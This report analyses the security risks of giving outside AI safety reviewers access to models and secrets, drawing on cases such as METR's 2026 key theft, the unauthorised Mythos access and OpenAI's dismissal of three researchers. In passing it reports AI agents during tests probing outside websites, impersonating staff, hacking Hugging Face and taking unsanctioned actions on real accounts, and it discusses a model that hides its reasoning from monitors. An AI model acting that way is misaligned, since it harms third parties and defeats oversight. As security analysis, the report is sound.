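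Irregular's error shows that three developers, each with its own security staff, relied on the same setting at the same supplier. No thief got in through the error, and Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

Reviewers can also share suppliers. METR's evaluation platform came from UK AISI, so a flaw in it could affect both organisations. Hacklido's *Braintrust AWS Breach* (2026) describes how an intruder got into one cloud account in May 2026 at Braintrust, a company whose platform other businesses use to evaluate AI products. Braintrust's customers then had to replace the keys they had stored there for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

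### Access that nobody closes

An account that stays open after a review is as risky as before but no longer has a purpose. If the chance of compromise is steady over time, an account opened for a one-week test and accidentally left open for a year carries 52 times the intended exposure. The true figure may be higher, because the reviewer has stopped using the account and won't notice a strange login.

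An account can stay open longer than it should because a test overruns and someone extends the deadline, a reviewer changes jobs, or the employee who arranged the access leaves the developer. METR removes most permissions when a person's role changes and checks the rest every quarter, so a permission missed the first time could last about three months. After its security incidents in 2026, METR also made its credentials expire sooner. Companies in other industries give auditors temporary accounts that disable themselves, as Charnock and colleagues note, so nobody has to remember to close them.

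Hurel and colleagues call access to computing infrastructure the "hardest to detect and revoke". Someone who can administer a server can create further accounts or install a hidden way back in, and these will still work after the original password is cancelled. Copies are even harder to withdraw, because a developer can't delete a file on another organisation's disk.

There is little public evidence of forgotten reviewer accounts. Hurel and colleagues' example is a contractor that left a folder of instructions for training Anthropic's model open to anyone. They acknowledge that this was a misconfiguration, and there is no evidence that anyone misused the folder. Forgotten accounts are a familiar problem in corporate security, so the risk is credible, but nobody has shown how common they are among AI reviewers.

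### Why a small reviewer may be easier to break into

A spy who wants a developer's material can attack anyone who holds a copy. If a reviewer keeps a copy behind weaker defences than the developer's, the reviewer is the easier target, and the developer's spending on its own security does not protect that copy.

Small organisations struggle to match a large company's defences because much of the cost doesn't shrink with size. Someone has to watch for intrusions at night whether an organisation has thirty staff or three thousand. The 2025 audit's list of METR's staff includes no separate security team; engineers and IT staff monitored the systems. METR hired a security lead only after the 2026 incidents, and was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer when it described those incidents.

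Being small has some security advantages. A reviewer with thirty employees has fewer accounts and machines to defend than a large developer, and can train each person individually. METR takes more precautions than many larger companies do. It gives new staff one-to-one confidentiality training with mock questioning, runs background checks, restricts which programs can run on its computers and commissions security tests at least once a year.

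A certificate doesn't settle whether a reviewer is secure enough. METR's Type 1 audit assessed whether its controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025, not whether they worked over the following months. The audit also excluded the separate environments where developers try out software, and the personal server from which the thief took METR's key wasn't part of the audited platform. The audit is useful evidence that METR had designed sensible protections, but an AI developer deciding whether to send weights would need to know much more, including whether those protections could stop an attack by a state.

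### Ten reviewers on company machines, or one with a copy at home

A developer could have the same model reviewed in two ways. In the first, ten reviewers work in the developer's offices on its laptops, and they can question the model but can't download it. In the second, a single reviewer keeps a copy of the weights on a server at home. The figures below assume the same 0.5% chance of compromise per person, and a 2% yearly chance that someone steals the home copy without involving the reviewer. The values for reach are also assumptions.

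| | Ten reviewers on company machines | One reviewer with a copy at home |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that an attacker compromises a reviewer | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Reach: chance that this access leads to the weights | 1% | 80% |
| Yearly chance of losing the weights through a reviewer | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| The same, including burglary or a direct attack on the home server | 0.05% | 2.4% |

A compromise is nearly ten times as likely with the ten reviewers as with the home copy, but the home copy is eight times as likely to lead to loss of the weights, even without counting burglary. The chance of loss from the home copy also keeps growing, to about 7% over three years, while the developer can close the ten accounts on the day the review ends.

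The result depends heavily on the 1% figure for the ten reviewers' reach. If the developer's network were so open that their reach was 8%, they would match the 0.4% in the table. A company laptop protects the weights only if the company has kept the weights out of reach of ordinary laptops. The ten reviewers also depend on the developer's login system, but an attacker who took over that system would get employees' accounts as well, so most of that risk would exist without any reviewers.

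The result is different for training methods. Suppose all ten reviewers read the training recipe and remember its main points, and the reviewer at home also has a copy. The yearly chance that the recipe is exposed through the ten is 4.9%, against about 2.5% for the one at home. The other nine add to the risk because the company's machines can't protect what people already know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some information only to part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. If only two of the ten ever see the recipe, the chance falls to about 1%.

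## Outside attackers who go through the reviewer

Someone without permission to see a developer's material may attack a reviewer who holds some of it, or who holds a credential that leads to it. The attacker may never touch the developer's own network. Nobody on the reviewer's side means to leak anything, although someone there may have made the mistake that lets the attacker in. Showing a training recipe to two reviewers instead of ten gives the attacker fewer people to target, but the attacker may still target those two.

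AI models have also attacked outside organisations during tests, as happened at Irregular, but those cases are failures to contain a model. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes a similar case from October 2026, in which agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI, and no one was using them to steal a developer's secrets.

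### Criminals and states

A criminal who steals a key to a model can use the model without paying, or sell that use to others. Almost any single working key will do, so the criminal can search many websites and take any keys they find. Each request adds to the key owner's usage figures, and the criminal loses access when the developer cancels the key.

A state's intelligence service is more likely to want things it can't buy, such as model weights, training methods or early knowledge of another government's plans. It chooses people for the jobs they hold and can spend months earning their trust. It gains most if the victim never discovers the theft. Changing a password afterwards doesn't recover the documents it has already copied.

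The two kinds of attacker therefore call for different defences. An alarm that sounds when spending jumps should catch a criminal who runs a model day and night, but not a spy who copies one report from a reviewer's shared folder. The spy may also have far more money and time.

Criminals and states have more similar aims when a developer restricts access to a model. A stolen key to a public model is worth no more than the thief would have paid for the same use. But a criminal can't buy access to an unreleased model, or to one without its usual filters, so they have to steal it from someone who has it, such as an evaluator.

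### The key stolen from METR in March 2026

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, but visitors were supposed to log in with a Google account. An AI tool had written much of the application, and a flaw in the code silently disabled the login check. Anyone could access the server for several days.

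METR, which disclosed the theft on 31 August, suspects that the thief found the server by searching newly registered websites for hastily built ones that seemed to involve AI agents. The thief got one of the agents to reveal its key and set up a way back into the server. Over the next three weeks the thief used the key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 in credits.

The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR didn't lose $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes that figure as the credits' commercial value rather than a direct financial loss. The developer, which METR doesn't name, still had to run the thief's requests on its computers.

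If METR's suspicion is right, the thief was looking for any exposed key and happened to find one belonging to a safety evaluator. In that case, the theft is good evidence that evaluators make the same mistakes as other organisations that use AI, but not that criminals target them specifically.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed for three weeks. Its researchers regularly use models very heavily, and when they test unreleased models they see many strange error messages, often false, about exceeding usage limits. METR's internal dashboard didn't show all staff when a developer was rejecting requests for exceeding those limits. And because METR wasn't paying, it had no budget to overrun, and that kind of key couldn't be given a spending limit.

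Much of this would apply to other evaluators too. A small business that usually spends a few hundred dollars a month on a model would soon notice a bill of $29,000 a day. An evaluator might not notice the theft, because its usage jumps whenever a large test begins and it gets no bill when it uses free credits. METR traced the theft and alerted the developer, which could see the requests arriving on its servers but may have taken the extra traffic for an ordinary evaluation.

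The theft also bypassed most of METR's security, because the researcher had put the key on a private server. In February, a month before the theft, METR (2026) had described defences that covered its own computers and most of the platforms it used. They included automatic monitoring for compromised accounts, and any alert unresolved after 12 hours went to someone more senior or better placed to deal with it.

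METR revoked all the researcher's access, stopped the server, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop after taking a copy for investigation. It then clarified its rules on putting METR credentials or data on outside machines, and applied them to contractors as well as employees. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the public internet. METR also added spending alerts to its keys where it could and reduced false alarms.

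### The exposed database of May 2026

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. METR reports that the hackers appeared to want money and may have been trying to get access to frontier models. They systematically probed METR's public systems, relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses, and tried to break into accounts and phish staff. These attackers had chosen METR, so the May campaign is better evidence that criminals see evaluators as worthwhile targets than the March theft was.

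METR made a mistake of its own at about the same time. It runs a public website where anyone can read transcripts of what models did in its tests, and it had unintentionally let visitors send their own queries to the database behind the site. The queries were supposed to reach only public records, but a visitor could exploit a bug to read unpublished results as well. Some of those results came from models that METR classes as sensitive, and somebody had put them there by accident.

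An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR took the query service offline and paid the researcher a reward. The attackers had also tried the service in passing during their wider campaign, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug or read anything non-public. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to exploit the bug, identify the right records and download them without causing any error messages.

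METR was also lucky. The attackers tried the service before METR knew about the campaign. When METR found out, it took down the service and nearly everything else it offered to the public, then restored the service a few days later without noticing the bug. METR knew by then that hackers were looking for a weakness, but they didn't return to this one.

### What METR's investigation found

METR sorts its data and credentials into four categories, with the tightest controls on the last two. The table applies its findings to each.

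| Category | Examples | March theft | May campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Released results and transcripts | Already public | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models; keys to those models | Thief took one key | Results exposed by the bug; no sign that attackers read them |
| Sensitive model access | Private models' outputs; hidden reasoning; keys to unreleased models or models without normal safeguards | No access found | Some outputs exposed by the bug; no sign that attackers read them |
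| Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, developers' internal incidents | No access found | No access found |

METR deliberately makes the first two categories easy for its researchers to work with, and the March thief got a key from the second. The researcher who lost it had no access to the last two categories, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage even though its monitoring failed. The barriers were less effective in May because they protect sensitive outputs only if staff store those outputs in the right place.

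The evidence that nothing sensitive got out comes from METR and its security consultant, Calif. After the March theft, METR searched its systems for signs of further intrusion, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Calif confirmed the findings and made its own assessment of what the thief had compromised. After the May campaign, METR hired Calif for more red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response.

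METR's conclusion about March is better supported than its conclusion about May, because Calif examined the March theft separately. The May conclusion depends on records of what the attackers did, and METR has since extended its logging of database queries, so the earlier records may have had gaps. But METR disclosed unflattering details, including that it restored the faulty service, which is some reason to trust the rest of its account.

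Many of the later changes limit the damage from a single mistake. METR now runs its public applications in a separate environment, so an error there shouldn't expose internal data. It has also shut down systems it no longer needed, narrowed permissions and begun to monitor keys for unusual use. During the May investigation, it cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data until it knew how far the attack had gone. A developer that relies on one evaluator for a release decision should plan for such an interruption.

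METR is unusual in having published an account of its near misses. Other evaluators may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, or may have had none. METR's two incidents therefore don't show that it is less secure than evaluators that have disclosed none.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

A month after the METR theft, Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview, one of its restricted models. It had announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to about 40 companies because it was so good at finding security flaws. The companies were to use it to strengthen their own defences before a wider release. Mozilla, for example, used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

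Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private chat group got into Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Accounts differ on whether one of them was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one. The group reportedly used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model online. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training services company.

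Anthropic's public statement confirmed much less. A spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning the computer systems a supplier uses for its work. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. When VKTR, a trade publication, covered the incident, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether their access had been cut off, or whether they had used the model's hacking abilities.

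The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting. SiliconANGLE (2026) says Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. This is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence for the source's claim that the group had used it regularly but not for cybersecurity, since a demonstration can't show what people did at other times.

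The contractor in this case was not a safety reviewer, so the same people could still have got in even if Anthropic had stopped using outside reviewers. The incident also only partly fits the threat of an outside attacker, because one member of the group already had some legitimate access. But it shows how information stolen from one supplier can help someone get in through another. A thief might use a reviewer's notes to learn where a developer keeps an unreleased model, even if the notes contained no passwords.

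David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. If each of 1,000 people had the 0.5% yearly chance of compromise assumed earlier, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be over 99%. The six METR employees at Anthropic would add very little risk for a model with that many users, but they might add much more for material that only a few dozen people can see.

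Lindner also said that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion. The group had a contractor's help, which a spy would have to get some other way. A capable intelligence service could well do that, but the chat group's success doesn't show that one did.

No model weights are known to have been lost in METR's incidents or the Mythos case. The March thief and the chat group sent requests to models running on someone else's computers, and the exposed database held models' answers. Weights have leaked after a developer shared them with outsiders, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in 2023, but no publicly known attack on a safety reviewer has led to such a leak.

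### State interest in people who work on AI policy

The closest publicly documented state operation targeted people who advise on AI policy. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes several phishing campaigns in July 2026 by a group that the company calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. The hackers wrote to American AI experts under the names of real people, including Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science office.

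Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) explains that the hackers' first emails were harmless invitations to join an invented advisory committee or contribute to a supposed Senate report. Only people who replied received a link, which led to a fake login page. The page passed their details to the real service as they typed, so the hackers could get into their accounts even if a one-time code was required.

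In February the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at an American think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude. Reviewers would easily believe such a message, because they regularly exchange drafts and questions with developers' staff. An attacker who took over a real employee's account could be even more convincing, since the reviewer couldn't detect the fraud from the address.

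The July campaign had fewer than ten targets, in a handful of organisations, according to *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters identified one of them, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at Penn. He thought the email "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field about it and realised the sender was an impostor.

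Proofpoint attributes the campaign to the Chinese group because of its malware, its internet infrastructure and the people it targeted. The evidence is circumstantial, as is normal in such cases, and the Chinese government has long denied cyber-espionage. Proofpoint thinks the choice of targets points to "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". If so, the hackers wanted to know what the US government would do about AI, and a reviewer's correspondence with officials would have been more useful to them than its copy of a training method.

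Some headlines made the campaign sound closer to the developers than it was. The title of Greig (2026), *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, mentions AI firms, but the article describes targets at universities, think tanks and law firms. A different group did target OpenAI employees, along with people in universities and government, in a 2024 campaign that Proofpoint linked to China and that is described in ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*. Spies can therefore approach a developer's staff directly, and need a reviewer only if the reviewer is easier to fool or has something the staff don't.

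Proofpoint advises likely targets to use passkeys or similar logins that work only on the genuine website. A person with such a login can't give a usable password to a fake page. METR already required this kind of login for its central accounts in February 2026, so the July technique would probably have failed against them. It might still have worked against a researcher's personal email account or an outside expert with whom METR had shared a draft.

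### No publicly known state attack on an AI reviewer

Public reporting up to October 2026 appears to contain no case of a state breaking into, or trying to break into, an AI evaluator or a government AI institute. Proofpoint hasn't named the targets of the July campaign, so one of them could have links to a reviewer, but it describes them as experts on regulation, export controls and national strategy.

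The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance. A competent spy tries to leave no trace, and a victim that does find one may keep quiet. A government institute may be unable to discuss an intrusion because of national security. Its official status wouldn't deter a foreign state, since attackers have broken into public regulators in other fields.

If each successful state intrusion at a reviewer has a one in ten chance of becoming public within a few years, the chance that three intrusions would all still be secret after that time is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. For thirty intrusions, it is about 4%. Nobody has been able to test the one in ten figure, but if it is right, the absence of public cases is good evidence against dozens of successful intrusions and almost no evidence against two or three.

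## Leaks by trusted people and accidental disclosure

People who have permission to see a developer's material can also expose it, without any attacker being involved. In a deliberate leak, such a person gives the material to someone without permission, such as a journalist or a competitor, or posts it on an online forum. Knowledge carried to a rival is harder to recognise, because the person may take only memories to a new job and may mean no harm. An accidental disclosure is a mistake, such as sharing a folder with the wrong settings or sending a draft to the wrong address.

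Passwords and encryption do little to stop a reviewer from deliberately leaking material or taking what they know to a new job, since the developer wants the reviewer to read it. A contract may deter someone who is tempted to leak, but it won't prevent mistakes. Software that checks folder settings can catch some mistakes, but not a careless conversation.

### Whistleblowing

A whistleblower discloses evidence of wrongdoing or danger to somebody who can act on it, such as a regulator, a legislator or a company's board. This may serve the public even if it breaks a confidentiality agreement. Suppose a reviewer finds that a developer's own tests showed its model could help someone make a nerve agent, and that the developer told the government the opposite. The reviewer could give the test results to the regulator in confidence, which would let the regulator act while few people see the dangerous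 details. Posting the model's answers online would also reveal the deception, but it would give the public instructions for making the nerve agent.

American law makes a similar distinction. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person isn't liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The Act covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It doesn't protect posts on a public forum, and it gives little protection to a reviewer who has found something dangerous but legal, which could easily happen in a field with so few binding rules.

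A reviewer who can lawfully publish an unwelcome conclusion has less reason to leak it. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. In a public letter the month before, evaluators had called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, according to Reuters. Anthropic's higher tiers let evaluators publish without its approval, so they may reduce the risk of leaks as well as make reviews more credible.

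### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. It considered applications case by case and allowed only non-commercial research. Approved applicants downloaded the files to their own machines. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files.

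Meta doesn't appear to have publicly identified who leaked the files. An approved researcher may have done it on purpose, but an impostor may also have got through the application process, or someone may have copied the files from a careless recipient. The case is therefore uncertain evidence of betrayal by a trusted person, but much better evidence that one unreliable recipient can expose files shared with many people.

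The model's size did not prevent the leak. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, but Meta had authorised the downloads and did not monitor the computer used for the later upload.

The LLaMA leak is weak evidence against supervised access. A reviewer who questions a model on the developer's servers has no copy of the weights to post, and one using a company laptop would first have to get the weights past the company's defences, as a dishonest employee would. Meta's arrangement was also closer to a limited publication than to a safety review, because Meta gave the files to many recipients for research of their own choosing. Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone in July 2023, so it probably valued secrecy less than a developer that keeps its weights private.

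Meta's experience raises a question about non-disclosure agreements, because they deter people only if the developer can find out who broke them. A developer that has to hand over copies can make each one slightly different, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it.

### The fear that reviewers will help rivals

Developers worry that reviewers embedded in their companies could take proprietary information to rivals, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said that, under measures being discussed, the developer's employees might observe embedded teams, and evaluators embedded at one laboratory might have to agree not to work at another at the same time.

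It is reasonable to worry that reviewers will take a developer's secrets to a competitor, because people move easily between reviewing AI and building it. In 2025, Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak of UK AISI led a well-known paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, and both later joined OpenAI. There is no public sign that either took another developer's secrets with him, but an evaluator who has worked with several companies' models is an obvious hire for a developer.

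Employees also change jobs, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. Suppose 300 employees and six reviewers know a training method, and a tenth of each group joins a rival each year. On average, 30 employees and 0.6 reviewers would take the method with them, so keeping the reviewers out would reduce the number of people taking it by about 2%. If only ten employees knew the method, one employee and 0.6 reviewers would leave with it, and keeping the reviewers out would reduce the number by more than a third. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that developers should apply special rules only to the most closely held secrets a reviewer sees.

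An observer could stop a reviewer from photographing a screen or opening an unrelated folder, but the reviewer could still remember a training method and disclose it later. Some employees might also keep quiet if the observer could hear them criticise the company. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would give the company much of the same protection without having a colleague listen to employees' interviews.

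A ban on simultaneous work for rival developers could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. If it applied only to individuals, METR could assign different people to each developer. If it applied to organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which it has worked inside in 2026, and one of them would lose an experienced reviewer. Either version would still let a person finish at one company on Friday and start at its rival on Monday. A waiting period would prevent this, but somebody would have to pay the reviewer in the meantime.

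According to Reuters, both developers were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, but Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some talks by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice is to redact confidential information. Such controls can keep a secret out of a published report, but they don't affect what a reviewer tells a future employer. Concern about rivals learning secrets is therefore a good reason to redact technical details, but not to control a reviewer's conclusions.

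An evaluation organisation has a strong reason to prevent leaks, since one serious breach could end its access to every developer. That reason is weaker for an individual about to leave the field. Dependence on access can also make reviewers too cautious. After investigating how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This worry affected their judgement when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stood by their findings.

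### Secrets that bear on safety

Redaction is simplest when a secret is irrelevant to a model's risk. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that reviewers may need information that developers consider crucial intellectual property to judge that risk, and that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra illustrates the problem, because reviewers rely on reading a model's written reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts that on 1 September 2026 the technology site The Information described a new technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called that report "confused" but also expressed concern about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor.

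If Astra does use such a technique, a rival would want to know how it works, and a safety reviewer would want to know how much reasoning it hides. The reviewer could find out some of this without seeing the design, for example by giving the model problems that require certain intermediate steps and checking whether it writes them down. But these tests measure only the current model, and the reviewer might need to understand the design to judge whether a larger version could hide much more.

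Anthropic told employees to share information with METR's embedded team except in categories it considers at high risk of leaking, including model architectures, according to The Wall Street Journal. This supports the Reuters account that architecture is off limits to METR. The rule protects architectural secrets well, but if an architecture made a model harder to monitor, METR might see the effect without being able to find the cause.

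OpenAI had a similar disagreement over the Hugging Face investigation. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak raised concerns that METR wouldn't get enough access. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. It isn't clear whether the concern about intellectual property caused those gaps.

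### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said it dismissed them because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

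The investigation that preceded the dismissals began within weeks of the Astra story. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Balesni, investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as that researcher. Greenblatt had been chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. He denies being the source of any confidential information in the Astra story.

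OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissals to their communication with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as writing that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation and wrote that "talking to METR was my job." Both deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

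Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason for her dismissal, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and says she asked OpenAI to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem. If Wang's account is right, OpenAI could have avoided the incident by removing access she no longer needed.

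OpenAI replied that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to keep using outside assessors. It acknowledged that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but denied that using it was the only reason for the dismissals.

The public evidence doesn't establish that any secret left OpenAI. The company hasn't disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and the researchers have an interest in denying wrongdoing. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sympathizes with the researchers but accepts that OpenAI could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining more.

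Even a proven leak of this kind would not necessarily be a reviewer's fault, since an employee who wants to tell a journalist about a new model can do so directly. It would count as a leak through reviewer access only if the information had reached the journalist through an outside researcher whom the employee could not otherwise have told. Nobody has publicly shown that this happened.

OpenAI and its staff had a similar dispute in 2024 over what a safety researcher may show to outsiders. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes the reported dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner disputed the leak allegation and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

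Clear rules would help with both security and openness. Korbak defended disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice", and they leave less for someone who steals a phone to find. But they also delete the record of what an employee told a reviewer. If the conversations had been on an approved channel that kept messages, OpenAI could have checked them for a leak, and an innocent employee could have proved there was none. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are."

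Unclear rules can also weaken a review, because reviewers depend on what employees tell them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The three dismissed researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far. METR published the results of its test of OpenAI's monitoring system on 22 October, though the work may have begun before the dismissals.

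### Mistakes with folders, reports and test environments

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that a contractor had left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's model open to anyone. The contractor wasn't a safety reviewer, but reviewers also use shared folders, and a comparable mistake exposed METR's database.

Someone may have misused the contractor's folder even though no evidence of it has been found. A stranger who opens a public folder looks like any other visitor and, unlike an intruder who guesses passwords, leaves no trail of failed logins. The owner may also have no record of who read which file. An organisation that discovers such a mistake should therefore assume that someone has copied anything valuable, unless its logs are good enough to rule that out.

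Reviewers can also disclose secrets in their published reports. Text covered by a black box in a PDF may still be copyable, and a chart may contain the data used to make it. A reviewer may also include a detail that seems harmless but reveals to a rival how the developer trained its model. The developer's staff are more likely to notice such details, so it makes sense for them to check a report before publication. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

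A partner's mistake can also let a model out of a test, as when Irregular's misconfigured environment allowed a Meta model to reach another company's systems. According to an oversight letter to OpenAI from Rep. Casar's office (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions that the task didn't require and that involved real outside accounts and services. This happened in UK AISI tests that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026. These cases mainly endangered other organisations, but an open connection could also let a model or an intruder send out test logs, credentials or a developer's unpublished results. A partner can catch the simplest errors by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before the test begins.

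## Breaches at regulators and inspectorates in other fields

Outside reviewers have worked with AI developers for only a few years, so they have few incidents to learn from. Bank regulators, security agencies and weapons inspectors have handled other organisations' secrets for much longer. Intruders have broken into some of these bodies, and in one case a government used inspectors as cover for its own spying.

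### The email breach at an American bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to Sagalow (2025). Some of its examiners work inside the banks, and Anthropic has compared its own embedded evaluators to them. But the OCC also holds copies of many bank documents, which banks often sent by email.

On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity in its staff's mailboxes. The OCC (2025) later told bank chief executives that an intruder had got in through a service account, which is used by software rather than a person, and that the account had administrator powers. The OCC disabled the account on 12 February. Banking Dive, a trade publication, cites a Bloomberg report that the intruder had reached more than 100 mailboxes and roughly 150,000 emails since May 2023, which would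 mean the intruder went unnoticed for about 21 months.

The first public notice made the breach sound minor. On 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Many banks first heard of the breach from news coverage in April, according to Sagalow. An AI developer whose reviewer reports a small breach should treat the first estimate as a minimum.

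Banks also worried that the breach may have exposed information that could help someone attack them. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly gave the OCC assessments of their own vulnerabilities. Banks also passed on the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands that can identify the targets of counterterrorism and espionage investigations. In mid-April the OCC still hadn't told the banks whether the intruder had seen any of this material.

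The intruder had access to confidential material, but nobody appears to have publicly traced a later attack on a bank to the breach. It was also unclear in April 2025 who was responsible. The banks' trade groups cited the breach as an example of attacks by foreign states. Such a long, quiet intrusion would be consistent with espionage, but that isn't enough to identify the intruder.

### How banks changed what they shared

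JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Bank of America paused some or all of their electronic sharing with the OCC, according to press reports, but Citigroup did not. A source told Banking Dive that Citigroup hadn't usually emailed classified information, and Robertson and colleagues point out that an OCC order had placed it under tighter supervision than its peers.

David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, called the pause "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC." That seems too strong, because although the banks had closed one channel, the examination continued through the OCC's on-site examiners, who kept their access to bank information.

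In June 2025, SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, and three other industry groups asked the US Treasury to let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems (SIFMA 2025). They complained that some local examiners had expected banks to keep submitting documents through the usual channels while OCC headquarters was still investigating the breach. They also reported an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. The groups want fewer examinations, so they have a reason to stress the burden, but each duplicated request can also put a copy of the same data on another agency's computers.

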